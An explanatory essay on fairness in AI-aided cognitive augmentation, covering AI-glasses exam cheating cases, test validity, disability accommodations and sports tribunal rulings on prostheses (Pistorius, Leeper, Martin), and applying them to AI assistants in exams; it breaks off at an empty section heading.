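# Fairness and AI cognitive augmentation in exams, hiring and the professions

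## What are these disputes about?

Cognitive augmentation means using a tool, drug or device to perform a mental task better than one would without it. The term covers both pocket calculators and brain implants. People rarely object to it until somebody else uses the performance to judge the performer, as examiners, employers and licensing bodies do. An aid that improves someone's performance may also earn them a better assessment, and people disagree about when it should.

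A 2026 case from New Zealand shows how hard it is to define the objection. Before a test at the University of Auckland, staff announced that nobody could wear smart glasses. These have a built-in camera and can send what the wearer sees to an outside helper or an AI assistant (a system built on a language model that drafts, answers, codes or advises on request). One student wore a pair anyway. Luka Forman of Radio New Zealand reported that an invigilator noticed the glasses, staff took them away, and the student carried on with the test. The university investigated and imposed a penalty, which it would not disclose. Forman reported no evidence that the glasses had supplied an answer.

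The student disobeyed a plain instruction, which is probably enough to justify a penalty but doesn't explain why the university gives the instruction. One possible reason is that the glasses offer an edge over classmates who cannot afford them. Another is that the mark would reflect the machine's knowledge instead of the student's. A third is that if the university tolerates one pair, the whole class will soon feel obliged to buy them. These wrongs call for different remedies, and how much each one matters depends on what the test is for.

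### Teaching, certifying and ranking

Institutions that test people teach them, certify that they meet a standard, and rank them for scarce places, often using one exam for all three. Specialists in testing have long kept such purposes apart. Three American associations, of education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME), jointly publish the field's reference work, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Its chapter on *Validity* describes a mathematics test that a school might use to place a pupil in a suitable course, to endorse a diploma, or to inform a college's admission decision. Each use needs its own evidence, because the score has to show something different each time: that the pupil will benefit from the course, has mastered a curriculum, or is likely to cope with college work.

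In teaching, an aid does harm only if it gets in the way of learning. A student revising tax law who asks an AI assistant why an answer was wrong puts nobody else at a disadvantage, but there is still a risk to the student. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, a study for the British think tank HEPI, found that AI freed time for deeper learning for some undergraduates and risked becoming a crutch for others. The Decoder, a news site, pointed to a case study in which medical students who relied on AI without human feedback performed worst and felt most confident. This is one case study, but a teacher can still notice and correct the kind of harm it found.

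AI help is harder to accept when a test certifies someone's ability, because strangers will act on the result. In May 2026 proctors in South Korea caught two people who had apparently worn AI glasses to the TOEIC, a test of English proficiency. The committee that runs the test voided both results and banned the pair for four years, according to IANS's *2 people caught cheating on English-language proficiency test using AI glasses* (2026). Employers often use such results in hiring, as Liu noted in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*. Using the glasses to practise English at home would be fine, but using them in the exam makes the certificate misleading, because an employer who reads it will expect the holder to manage an English phone call without help.

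When an exam ranks candidates, cheating also harms the other candidates. The man who came top in South Korea's 2026 tax accountant exam later confessed that he had photographed the questions and used AI to answer them. He got 159 of 160 first-stage questions right, and four proctors noticed nothing, as Jung reported in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (2026). He had hidden a miniature camera in a correction-tape dispenser. A button on a modified calculator sent the pictures through his smartphone to a laptop at home, and the answers appeared on a tiny monitor. In December the National Tax Service annulled his result and barred him from the exam for five years, according to Yonhap's *NTS invalidates top scorer's tax accountant exam result for cheating* (2026).

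That exam both certifies candidates and ranks them. Under the 2021 rules, as described in Kim's *National Tax Service Sets Minimum Passing Number*, a second-stage candidate passes with at least 40 out of 100 in every subject and an average of at least 60. If fewer than 700 people meet this standard, the tax service fills the remaining places in rank order from those who scored at least 40 in every subject. The minimum for 2026 was again 700 (The Asia Business Daily, *Minimum Number of Certified Tax Accountant Passers Set at 700 This Year*, 2026).

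Suppose that under such a rule 600 honest candidates average 60 or more, so another 100 get in by rank. If a cheat also reaches 60, only 99 places are left to fill by rank, and the lowest-ranked of those 100 fails. If 750 honest candidates reach 60 instead, they all pass and the cheat displaces nobody, though the public still gets a tax accountant whose competence nobody has tested. Whether the cheat displaces an honest candidate therefore depends on how everyone else did that year, but the cheating harms the certificate either way.

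### The aids, and which of them people already use

The disputes concern roughly four kinds of aid. Reference tools, such as dictionaries, calculators and search engines, have been common for so long that few people think of them as augmentation. Stimulant drugs are commonly prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and some healthy students take them without a prescription, hoping to concentrate for longer. AI assistants are recent but already widespread. Brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain to a computer by reading its signals or sending signals to it, are still used mostly by patients and research volunteers.

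AI assistants have become ordinary, most clearly among students. In the HEPI survey of 1,054 full-time British undergraduates, Stephenson and Armstrong found that 95% used AI in some form and 94% used generative AI to support assessed work. These figures count any use, from checking a reference to drafting an essay, so they don't measure how much of the thinking students hand over.

Accountancy gives some idea of the scale of AI use at work. Researchers at the Korean Accounting Association expect AI to cut accounting firms' demand for audit staff by about 10% over the next three to five years, according to Park (2026), in *Aspiring accountants face tougher odds as AI reshapes hiring*. This forecast is about jobs, so it is only indirect evidence of AI use. It does mean that Korean candidates are sitting exams that forbid AI in order to enter a profession that is rapidly adopting it.

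Smart glasses contain the same assistant but make it harder for an invigilator to see, so South Korea's education ministry had staff inspect every candidate's glasses at the November 2026 college entrance exam (Reuters, *South Korea to inspect glasses worn by exam candidates*, 2026).

### What a calculator does to a score

Two terms from testing theory make the disagreement more precise. A construct is the ability or knowledge that a test's designers want it to measure. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion somebody draws from it about a person. In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley defined validity more simply as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure", as quoted in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. AERA, APA and NCME consider it a mistake to speak of the validity of a test, because the same score can support one conclusion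 and fail to support another.

An arithmetic test is meant to measure the ability to compute. If a pupil uses a calculator, the calculator does the computing, so a high score shows little more than that the pupil can use one. Center for Assessment's *A Framework to Support States in the Selection, Documentation, and Use* gives this as an example of an aid that alters the construct, meaning the ability being tested. In Utah, a pupil in grades 3 to 5 who gets a calculator for the state mathematics test receives a score of "non-proficient", however many answers are right, according to guidance from Jordan School District.

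In a physics exam, the same calculator may make the score better evidence of how well a student understands physics. If two students without calculators both see that momentum is conserved in a collision, but one makes a mistake in long division, they get different marks for a reason unrelated to physics. Test specialists call this construct-irrelevant variance, and the calculator removes some of it. The College Board, which runs the American Advanced Placement exams, allows calculators in both sections of its Physics C exams. It doesn't allow them in some parts of its calculus and precalculus exams, according to its *AP Exams Calculator Policy*.

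The same question arises for disabled students. Universities owe them reasonable accommodation, meaning changes to rules or conditions that let them take part on equal terms. The University of Montana's *Calculator use as a reasonable accommodation* allows a basic calculator unless using it would fundamentally alter the essential objectives of the course. A student whose disability affects calculation could therefore use one in a physics exam but perhaps not in an arithmetic exam.

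This approach is harder to apply to AI assistants. A calculator does one separable part of a task, so examiners can decide whether that part belongs to the construct, but an assistant can do nearly everything a written exam requires. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports that engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology ran an undergraduate exam through a pair of AI glasses. The answers earned 92.5%, which would have put the glasses in the top five of more than 100 students. If the construct is the candidate's own command of the subject, a candidate who uses such an assistant has little left to demonstrate.

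A test can also fail by leaving out something it ought to measure. An exam that bans every tool, for example, cannot show whether a future accountant would catch an AI assistant's mistakes. One could therefore argue that the exam's construct, the set of skills it is meant to measure, is out of date. This is a serious argument for changing the exam, but it does not justify a candidate secretly using a banned tool, because everyone who reads the score will assume the candidate followed the existing rules.

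### Four complaints

When the Korean top scorer apologised, he said his pass was "not the result of fair effort", a remark that The Straits Times' *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026) carried. "Fair" could refer to any of four complaints, which people often run together:

1. The candidate broke a rule.
2. The candidate had an aid that others could not get.
3. The score no longer measures the person.
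4. Everyone else must now use the aid too, or lose.

A complaint that someone broke a rule does not require proof that they gained an advantage. In May 2026, supervisors at Symbiosis International University in Pune found two engineering students wearing smart glasses in an exam. Officials had found no evidence of cheating, but they barred both students from exams until an inquiry had finished, as The Bridge Chronicle reported in *Pune* (2026). The complaint does require that students were told about the rule. Guidance for teaching staff at the University of Central Florida (UCF) allows them to bar smart glasses from a test if they have warned students in advance. The complaint also applies only where the rule does. Australian universities name smart glasses in their exam rules but are much vaguer about lecture theatres and libraries, a gap that Future Campus criticises in *Smart Glasses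 Expose Blind Spot In University Policy*. Nor can the complaint settle what the rule should be. If Auckland permitted the glasses tomorrow, wearing them would no longer break a rule, but any other problem with them would remain.

The complaint of unequal access fits the Korean case badly, even though the gadget costs between $350 and $750 by Forman's account. Other candidates could also have bought a small camera and used a phone and a laptop, but the top scorer was willing to cheat. The complaint has more force where AI is allowed, though money is only part of the inequality there. According to The Decoder, fewer than half of the British undergraduates felt that their lecturers supported them in learning to use AI, with clear differences by social background and gender. Giving everyone the same tools and training would meet this complaint, but it might not leave anyone better off where the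 prize is a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

If Auckland permitted the glasses and gave every student a pair, nobody would be breaking a rule or going without. But the validity complaint would be stronger than before, because no student's mark would reflect their own ability. Invalid marks also harm many people who never sat the exam. In *Unis are going back to in‑person exams* (2026), Jha quoted Ian Bauckham, England's chief regulator of qualifications, warning of grades "which are no longer reliable, no longer trustworthy".

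Some researchers would change exams before policing AI glasses. In *AI Smart Glasses and the Future of Academic Integrity*, Eaton, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that treating the glasses as cheating devices overlooks their value for accessibility and cognitive support. They also expect enforcement to affect people unevenly, because more and more people wear technology for medical reasons. They want assessment in which using AI to cheat becomes irrelevant. Their argument is persuasive for teaching and for certifying people whose jobs will involve AI, but weaker for exams with a limited number of places, where examiners still have to distinguish between candidates. As a modest compromise, invigilators at Auckland tape over the camera but leave the lenses uncovered for students who need their smart glasses to see.

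The last complaint concerns implicit coercion, in which nobody orders people to use an aid, but they feel pressure to adopt it because refusing means losing to those who use it. One candidate for Korea's certified public accountant exam told Park that people who had "played by the rules" were losing out. He had prepared for at least three years and missed the pass mark by less than a point. The exam's quota had fallen from 1,250 in 2024 to 1,150 in 2026. He thought it almost naive to assume that nobody had cheated in recent years. His evidence was thin, since the man who confessed had also tried his camera on the accountants' exam and failed it. But a candidate who believes that rivals are using AI faces the same pressure to use it whether or not they are.

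People who would rather do the work themselves can feel pressure to use an aid even when no one is cheating and the aid is legal, cheap and fully compatible with what the test measures. Some of the 95% of British undergraduates who use AI may be in this position, but the figure doesn't show how many.

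## What have tribunals decided about prostheses and other aids in sport?

Examiners can punish a broken rule without proving any advantage, but sports arbitrators have had to work out how much an aid helps runners who cannot race without one. Their rulings might offer a test that carries over to AI. Most of them come from the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which hears appeals against sports federations. Two double amputees, Oscar Pistorius of South Africa and Blake Leeper of the United States, each asked the court to let them run the 400 metres against able-bodied athletes. Pistorius won in 2008, while Leeper lost in 2020 and again in 2021.

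Both men ran on carbon-fibre blades, which compress like springs on landing and return some of the energy they absorb but cannot add any. A blade weighs less than a calf and foot and never tires, but it cannot push off from the starting blocks as an ankle can. The arbitrators used the term "overall competitive advantage" for the net effect of an aid's benefits and drawbacks.

### Pistorius and "any advantage, however small"

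In 2007 the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF, now World Athletics) banned technical devices with "springs, wheels or any other element that provides the user with an advantage" over athletes without such a device. That summer Pistorius raced against able-bodied men in Rome. He sped up in the second half of the race while they slowed down, and the federation asked a laboratory in Cologne to find out why.

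The legal commentator McArdle (2008) noted that the federation also told the Cologne team what to look at. The team used inverse dynamics, which calculates the load on each joint from a runner's movements and the force on the ground. It also measured how much oxygen Pistorius used and how much lactate built up in his blood during a simulated 400 metres. The IAAF's council concluded from the results that he ran with less mechanical effort than able-bodied athletes, and that the blade had an advantage of more than 30% over a healthy ankle joint. It barred him in January 2008.

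But the 30% figure concerned only the ankle joint, and the Cologne team had tested only part of the race. On the federation's instructions, it studied Pistorius running at speed in a straight line and left out the start and the acceleration, where a man with no calf muscles should lose the most time. The figure therefore reflected the blade's main advantage without its main disadvantage.

Pistorius's side commissioned its own tests in Houston from a team of six, including Peter Weyand, Matthew Bundle, Hugh Herr and Alena Grabowski, all four of whom were later involved in Leeper's case. The team found that he used energy and tired at much the same rate as able-bodied runners. These tests were also incomplete, because a treadmill has no starting blocks or bends, so nobody had yet worked out the net effect of the prostheses over a whole lap.

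The Court of Arbitration for Sport issued *2008/A/1480* (2008) on 16 May of that year. The IAAF had argued that a device broke the rule if it gave any advantage, however small, at any point in the race. On that reading, a blade that slowed its user by two seconds at the start and saved a tenth of a second in the home straight would be illegal, even though the user would be better off without it. The panel held that a device which does more harm than good gives no advantage in any sensible meaning of the word. It wrote that banning a passive blade without convincing proof of a net advantage "flies in the face of both legal principle and common sense". The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2020) later set out this passage.

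The IAAF accepted that it had the burden of proof, so it would lose if it could not establish the disputed facts. Its evidence covered only part of the race, and the Houston results contradicted its claim about energy. It lost, although nobody had shown that the blades gave Pistorius no advantage. The panel limited its ruling to Pistorius and one model of blade, the Cheetah Flex-Foot, and left the IAAF free to try again if it found better evidence.

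Some of that evidence already existed, because the Houston researchers had also recorded how Pistorius moved his legs. According to the IAAF, the arbitrators never saw these data. When the team published them in 2009, its members disagreed about them. Pistorius swung his legs into position 17% faster than the average of six 100-metre record holders, although his top speed was 10% lower than theirs. Weyand and Bundle thought this showed beyond reasonable doubt that he had an advantage, while Herr and Grabowski thought the data were inconclusive, or that he might even be at a disadvantage. Pistorius ran at the London Olympics in 2012.

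### Compared with whom?

By 2015 the IAAF was worried about more than one athlete. Markus Rehm, a German long jumper with one prosthetic leg, won that year's para-athletics world title with a jump that, according to the IAAF, would have won gold at the two previous Olympics. The IAAF rewrote its rule to ban any mechanical aid unless the athlete could establish, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), that it gave no overall competitive advantage over "an athlete not using such aid".

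In June 2018, Leeper ran a 400-metre race in Prague in 44.42 seconds, 0.48 seconds faster than the qualifying time for the Tokyo Olympics. The IAAF refused to recognise the result under this rule. He applied for clearance in July 2019, lost in February 2020 and appealed.

The arbitrators first had to decide who was meant by "an athlete not using such aid". They needed a comparator, the real or imagined performance against which to judge the aided one. Leeper's lawyer proposed the other elite runners Leeper would race against. When the panel asked whether this meant that Leeper had an advantage only if he beat them all, the lawyer did not answer directly.

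The Court of Arbitration for Sport considered three possible comparators for Leeper running on his prostheses. If the comparator were the best runner in the world, a mediocre runner could use any device that didn't make him faster than the champion. If it were Leeper without prostheses, every working prosthesis would count as an unfair advantage. If it were some other able-bodied runner, real or imaginary, somebody would have to decide how good that runner was, and the panel could not think of a principled way to do so.

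The only comparison left was with Leeper himself, as he would have run if he had been born with intact legs. He could use the blades if they only made up for his disability, but if they made him faster than he would have been without it, he had an overall competitive advantage. So a man who runs 45 seconds on blades has an unfair advantage if he would have run 47 on intact legs, but not if he would have run 44. His finishing position in the race makes no difference.

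This reading does not match the rule's wording. The IAAF, which proposed the same reading, conceded some tension with the wording, and the panel said that it should read any ambiguity against the federation that drafted the rule. Still, it is hard to name a better comparator. Grabowski, who had tested Leeper for his application, had also set out to estimate how fast Leeper would run with biological legs.

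Nobody can measure how fast Leeper would have run with intact legs, because he was born without most of his calf muscles, shin bones and feet, and had amputations at the age of four. Grabowski and her colleagues protested that only tests before and after amputation, with an identical twin as the control, would satisfy the federation's reviewers. The panel accepted that any answer would be an informed estimate, so the outcome could depend on which side had the burden of proof.

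### Who has to prove it?

The 2015 rule required athletes to prove that a prosthesis gave them no overall advantage. In 2016 Rehm arranged a study of his prosthesis, but the experts could not say whether it gave him an overall advantage, and he accepted that he had not met the burden of proof. If the burden had been on the federation, the same inconclusive study would have been a reason to let him jump.

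The rule formally applied to every athlete, but it mostly affected disabled people, because few able-bodied runners want a mechanical aid and an amputee cannot run without one. The Court of Arbitration for Sport called this indirect discrimination, so the IAAF had to show that the rule was a necessary, reasonable and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

The panel agreed that a federation may aim to have talent, training and effort decide races. It rejected Leeper's claim that officials had written the rule to keep disabled athletes out, but found that they had treated those athletes' interests as secondary at best.

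The panel also agreed that the federation had reason for concern. Double below-knee amputees are very rare, yet six of them had run the 400 metres faster than 97.8% of elite runners. The panel added that 29 had broken 50 seconds, the benchmark for a world-class man, but this looks like a mistake. The federation reported that 29 such men appeared in the rankings and nine had broken 50 seconds, while its experts at the University of Queensland counted ten under 51. The six fastest runners are enough to raise the concern, but the wider group was much less remarkable than the panel thought.

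The panel held that suspicion of an advantage did not justify making the athlete disprove it. To meet the rule, Leeper needed laboratory measurements of his acceleration, top speed, endurance, oxygen use and running on bends, and an estimate of how each would change if he had biological legs. He had free expert help, which most disabled athletes would not have, but the Queensland experts still found his study too narrow. They suggested that he could have recruited Olympic-level runners, trained them to use devices that imitated his blades, and timed them with and without the devices. The panel noted that Leeper was apparently expected to arrange and pay for all this himself.

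He also had no procedure to follow. The IAAF took eight months to tell him what an application should contain and another seven to decide it, and it skipped the last stage of its own process. For new running shoes, the IAAF had published the steps and promised to try to finish any examination within 30 days. Under a neighbouring rule on "any technology or appliance", the IAAF bore the burden of proof, and its lawyers couldn't explain why a disabled runner should bear it instead.

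The IAAF's best argument was a comparison with the drug rules. An athlete who needs a banned drug for an illness must show that it is highly unlikely to do more than restore normal health, and no panel had ever found this requirement unlawful. The arbitrators saw the similarity, but noted that nothing suggested the drug rules fell especially hard on disabled athletes. They found the argument that Leeper controlled the evidence less persuasive, because the federation could study his races and a panel could hold it against him if he unreasonably refused to be tested.

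So the panel removed the part of the rule that put the burden of proof on the runner. From then on, the federation would have to prove that a prosthesis gave an advantage, and any real doubt would count in the runner's favour.

### 1.81 seconds or eight?

Leeper won the argument about the law but lost the case, mostly because of data his own experts had collected. The federation's experts proved an advantage without doing any tests, which is unusual. They could do so because both sides trusted Grabowski's raw measurements and disagreed only about what they implied.

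The two sides agreed that the blades slowed his start. They also agreed that he gained nothing in running economy or aerobic capacity. Weyand and Bundle, now on the federation's side, even accepted that he tired during a sprint just as able-bodied runners do, so the fact that carbon fibre never tires could not explain his results. Yet his best race before the tests had a very odd shape. The Court of Arbitration for Sport set out these times alongside the averages for the able-bodied finalists at the 2017 world championships:

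| Part of the race | Leeper, Prague 2018 | Finalists' average, 2017 | Leeper's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 m | 11.92 s | 11.01 s | 0.91 s slower |
| Second 100 m | 10.32 s | 10.07 s | 0.25 s slower |
| Third 100 m | 10.84 s | 11.02 s | 0.18 s faster |
| Last 100 m | 11.32 s | 12.57 s | 1.25 s faster |

Edwin Moses, the former Olympic hurdles champion, testified for the federation that elite runners usually take about 1.2 seconds longer over the second half of a 400-metre race than the first. Leeper ran the second half slightly faster than the first. His coach said Leeper had trained to make up for his slow start. Moses thought starting slowly on purpose would be "almost suicidal" for a 400-metre runner. Either way, the table compares Leeper with other people, but the panel needed to compare him with himself.

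Grabowski's team tried to do this by estimating how much time Leeper lost to each drawback of the blades. Out of the blocks, his greatest acceleration was 3.60 metres per second squared, against 6.42 for a group of mid-level able-bodied sprinters. From these figures, the team's model predicted that he would run 100 metres in 12.45 seconds on blades and in 11.04 if he could accelerate like the sprinters, a difference of 1.41 seconds. On a bend he lost 6% of his speed where able-bodied runners should lose 3%, which added another 0.40 seconds over the race. In total, the blades slowed him by 1.81 seconds.

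The model's error was bigger than the effect it was supposed to measure. Leeper had run 100 metres on his blades in 10.91 seconds, which was 1.54 seconds faster than the model predicted and also faster than its prediction for him with working legs. Grabowski answered that athletes always run faster on a track than in a laboratory, and that the same method had also predicted times that were too slow for the able-bodied sprinters, by 0.75 seconds. This is a fair defence of the claim that Leeper started more slowly than they did, which nobody disputed, but it gives less support to the model's exact estimate of the effect.

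The panel didn't need an exact figure and accepted that the slow start added between 0.5 and 1.41 seconds to his time. The evidence on bends conflicted, because in Prague he had slowed less on them than able-bodied runners do. But the burden of proof was now on the federation, so the panel gave him the benefit of the doubt and accepted that bends added up to 0.4 seconds.

The panel did not accept that the blades gave Leeper no advantage to offset these losses. His best 400-metre time was by then 44.38 seconds. Subtracting 1.81 seconds implies that he would have run 42.57 with intact legs, nearly half a second faster than the world record. Subtracting 1.41 seconds from his 100-metre time gives 9.50, which also beats the world record. The panel thought it unlikely that Leeper would have been the fastest sprinter in history but for his disability. The Queensland experts had similarly argued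 that if blades really slowed runners by 1.81 seconds, eight of the ten fastest double below-knee amputees would have been among the top 1% of able-bodied runners had they had intact legs.

The federation's experts had an explanation for the missing seconds, which was that Leeper was running on very long legs. On his blades he stood 189.2 centimetres tall. Para-athletics has a maximum allowable standing height, which officials calculate from the parts of the body that an amputee still has, and Leeper's was 174.4 centimetres. Weyand and Bundle reasoned as follows:

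1. A runner's speed is the distance that the body travels while a foot is on the ground, divided by the time that the foot stays there.
2. That distance is roughly the length of the leg.
3. Leeper's legs measured 107 centimetres with the blades. Legs in proportion to his body would measure 92, which is 14% less.
4. If his foot spent the same time on the ground, his top speed would also fall by 14%, from 11.4 to 9.8 metres per second.

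If the whole race slowed in proportion, 44.38 seconds would become about 51.6. Their own model, which also accounts for a runner's aerobic speed, added about eight seconds. Subtracting Grabowski's 1.81 seconds from that still leaves the blades with an advantage of more than six seconds.

The main dispute is over the assumption about time on the ground. Grabowski called the eight-second figure "an overly simplistic guess", because a runner on shorter legs compensates, for example with quicker steps. She and Herr relied on an experiment in which five double amputees ran on blades of different heights and showed no significant change in top speed. The panel gave this little weight. Five runners are too few for that result to show that height has no effect, and the researchers had also changed the shape and stiffness of the blades. On their usual blades, four of the five had run fastest when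 they were two or four centimetres taller. If height made no difference at all, Leeper would run just as fast on the shortest blades he could manage as on a pair so tall that he wobbled.

The federation's account was also less extraordinary than that of Leeper's lawyers, which could be true only if he was the greatest sprinter who ever lived. The federation's account implied that he would have run about 50 or 51 seconds with intact legs, and more than 9,000 men ran 51 seconds or better in 2019.

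Eight seconds may be too high, however. In 2011 Leeper raised his blades so that he stood 189.2 centimetres tall. He ran 50.14 seconds the next year and 44.38 in 2019 at that same height, so nearly six seconds of improvement must have come from something else. His coach credited training, though Leeper had also changed to another maker's blades. If the height had given him a net six seconds all along, he would have run about 56 seconds without that advantage in 2012, the year he won Paralympic silver. The panel avoided this difficulty by finding only that the blades made him "several seconds" faster, since under the rule any net advantage was enough to bar them.

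### The objections to the height limit

The decision therefore depended heavily on how tall Leeper would have been with biological legs, and his side argued that nobody knew. Athletics has no height limit for able-bodied runners, many of whom are as tall as he was on his blades. The formula also estimates height in bare feet, but the federation let other runners wear soles up to four centimetres thick.

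The panel replied that able-bodied runners need no limit because their legs already grow in proportion to their bodies, within a fairly generous range, and they cannot lengthen them. This is a good answer if the formula is accurate. But Leeper testified that his permitted height in 2011 was 189.2 centimetres. Para-athletics officials replaced the formula used then with effect from 2018, and a 2016 study had found that it overestimated height by seven centimetres on average. For Leeper, the old and new formulas differed by nearly 15 centimetres. The new formula may well be better, but such a large change in one man's "natural" height is a reason for some humility about the result.

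On 26 October 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2020) announced that it had partly upheld the appeal. Leeper's lawyers responded the same day with a press release, Winston & Strawn's *Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) Invalidates World Athletics Rule* (2020), accusing the court of barring him "on Racially Discriminatory Grounds". Leeper is Black, and his lawyers objected that the height formula came from measurements of white and Asian people. During the case, Grabowski had raised only a more general doubt about whether the formula was based on a proper sample.

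The charge deserves a better answer than the award gives it, because average body proportions do differ between populations. Leeper's sitting height was 91.4 centimetres, which is 52% of the 174.4 centimetres the formula allowed him and 48% of the 189.2 centimetres he ran at. A more representative sample might have narrowed the gap between those heights, but it would have had to close nearly all of it to make his blades fair, because the panel had already allowed a generous margin for the variety of human bodies. The objection is a strong argument against using 174.4 centimetres as an exact limit, but a much weaker argument that 189.2 centimetres was his natural height.

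The ruling covered only one pair of blades at one height, so Leeper could try again with a shorter pair. He took the case to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, made a new application to World Athletics and then brought a second case at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, according to LawInSport's *Why Blake Leeper is not running at the Tokyo Olympic Games*. The court dismissed the second appeal in June 2021, and he missed the Games. Under the rules in force in 2020, a runner with an unapproved aid could still enter some international meetings, but his result would be listed separately.

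### A golf cart and the nature of the game

Under American disability law, the first question is instead whether allowing the aid would change the activity itself. Casey Martin was a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder in his right leg. Walking a course caused him severe pain and risked blood clots and a fracture that might lead to amputation. The PGA Tour, which runs the main professional competitions in the United States, let players ride in carts in the first two stages of its qualifying tournament but made them walk in the third. Martin asked for a cart for the third stage, and the Tour refused.

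The Americans with Disabilities Act requires organisations that serve the public to make reasonable accommodations, unless they can show that a change would "fundamentally alter" what they offer by removing something essential to the activity. In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for the golfer by seven votes to two.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, described two ways a change could go too far. It might alter something so basic that it would be unacceptable even if it applied to everybody, such as doubling the width of the hole. Or it might be minor but give the disabled player an advantage over the others as well as access to the game.

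Stevens thought that a cart did neither. He reasoned that the essence of golf was making shots, and that the general rules of golf did not require anyone to walk. The Tour also allowed carts on its senior circuit and in early qualifying. The Tour argued that walking tested players' stamina by tiring them, and champions such as Jack Nicklaus and Arnold Palmer supported its position. But the trial judge had found that walking a course used only about 500 calories over five hours. Even with a cart, Martin had to walk about a mile in each round between the cart and his ball, and the judge found that this tired him more than walking the full course tired his rivals.

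Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, replied in dissent that the rules of a game are all arbitrary, so no court can say which are essential. In his view, walking was part of golf if the Tour wanted it to be. Scalia also objected to adjusting rules for individuals. He described sport as the "measurement, by uniform rules, of unevenly distributed excellence", and on that view a competitor with a weak leg has less of one kind of excellence. He imagined the parents of a boy with attention deficit disorder demanding that he get a fourth strike in baseball.

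Scalia had a point about essences, which is why the majority's strongest evidence was the Tour's own behaviour. The Tour let players ride through most of the qualifying rounds, so it could hardly maintain that walking was essential to the competition. The objection to individual adjustments is harder to dismiss. Leeper's case shows how much scientific evidence a tribunal may have to examine before it can decide whether an adjustment goes too far.

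The Supreme Court avoided most of that work because it compared Martin's tiredness with that of his competitors and didn't ask how well he would have played on two good legs. The Lausanne panel later found that sort of comparison arbitrary. It was enough in Martin's case because walking was marginal to golf and the difference in tiredness was large. Running is the whole of a 400-metre race, so a court could not treat Leeper's blades as a marginal matter. They would probably fail the second part of Stevens's test, since a blade that takes several seconds off a runner's natural time gives him more than access.

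## Can the test for prostheses be applied to aids for thinking?

The Leeper panel compared the runner on his blades with the same man as he would have been with intact legs. Its test amounts to a subtraction:

*advantage = performance with the disability and the aid − likely performance with neither*

An aid passes if the result is zero or less. The formula is not specific to running, so one can also apply it to exam marks.

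In an invented example, a dyslexic candidate sits a history exam marked out of 100. She would score 52 with no aid, 61 if she dictated her answers to a computer, and 78 with a generative AI assistant, which can compose answers as well as write them down. Without dyslexia she would probably score 64. Dictation passes the test because it leaves her three marks below that score, while the assistant fails because it puts her 14 marks above it.

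Bioethicists draw a similar line between treatment, which restores normal functioning, and enhancement, which goes beyond it. Of the 26 marks the assistant adds, 12 make up for her dyslexia and the other 14 are enhancement. She might therefore ask for an assistant that only tidies her sentences, much as Leeper could have tried shorter blades.

The result depends on the figure of 64, which nobody can observe. Examiners could estimate it from how well she discusses history aloud, but only as a range. If they think she would more likely than not have beaten 61 without dyslexia, dictation passes the test regardless of who has the burden of proof. If they can say only that the figure lies between 55 and 70, and not which side of 61 is more likely, whoever has the burden loses, whether she must prove that dictation gives her no advantage or the exam board must prove that it does. The assistant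 fails in either case, because 78 is above the whole range. The burden of proof therefore matters only for aids that bring a candidate close to the baseline.

### When the user has no disability

The panel wrote its formula for disabled athletes. For a user without a disability, "performance with neither" is ordinary unaided performance, so any improvement counts as an advantage. A student who scores 64 alone and 80 with an AI assistant fails the test, but so does a student who gains one mark from a better pen.

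Athletics avoids this absurdity with a separate rule on technology. As the Court of Arbitration for Sport set out, that rule compares the athlete's performance with what he could have achieved using permitted equipment. Exam boards could likewise treat pens, and calculators in physics, as part of the baseline. But they would have to decide what to permit before making the comparison, so they could not use it to decide whether to permit AI.

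In practice, exam boards don't make candidates without disabilities prove that an aid has no effect. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK's eight largest exam boards, sets the rules on adjustments for school exams. Its rules let schools provide a word processor, with the spelling check and predictive text switched off, to a candidate who normally works on one, according to *GCE A-level and GCSE*, a ministerial answer by Gould (2026). Some of these candidates presumably write more than they would by hand, but nobody adjusts their marks to account for this.

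### Where the comparison with blades breaks down

The Leeper panel thought it especially reasonable to ban an aid that most athletes could not use in practice. This argument doesn't apply to AI assistants, which most candidates could easily obtain. A board that wants to ban them needs another reason, such as protecting the validity of the marks.

AI assistants are also much easier to test than prostheses. Researchers can give students two equivalent exam papers in random order, one with an assistant and one without. Nobody could time Leeper with and without biological legs. For students with no disability, this experiment provides both numbers in the formula. For the dyslexic candidate, it provides the 52, the 61 and the 78, but not the 64, because researchers cannot remove the dyslexia. That score would have to be estimated, which would cause the same trouble as it did in Leeper's case.

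A ruling on AI would also go out of date quickly. Leeper waited more than a year for a decision on one pair of blades, and AI developers often replace a model in less time. *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, advises boards to keep their arrangements under review for this reason.

It probably makes more sense to rule on functions than on products. The University of Oxford's *Use of AI in common Disabled Students’ Allowance Assistive Technology (AT) software* (2026) does this by classing software features such as speech recognition as "AI-Light" if they involve no generative AI. If the same program also has optional generative features, the classification depends on which features the student uses.

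The most important difference is that people disagree more about what an exam is for than about what a race is for. The panel left it to the athletics federation to say what should decide a race. A history exam might be meant to test memory, argument or prose, and Ofqual accepts that exams for some qualifications may partly assess the use of AI.

An aid can therefore pass the Leeper test and still stop an exam from assessing a skill it is meant to assess. JCQ's *Access Arrangements and Reasonable Adjustments* (2025) gives the example of an A-level art candidate who has no hands, cannot paint with her mouth or feet, and wants somebody else to paint at her instruction. If the helper painted no better than she would have done with hands, she would have no advantage under the Leeper test. JCQ forbids the arrangement anyway, because painting is one of the skills the exam assesses.

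### The law on tests and jobs

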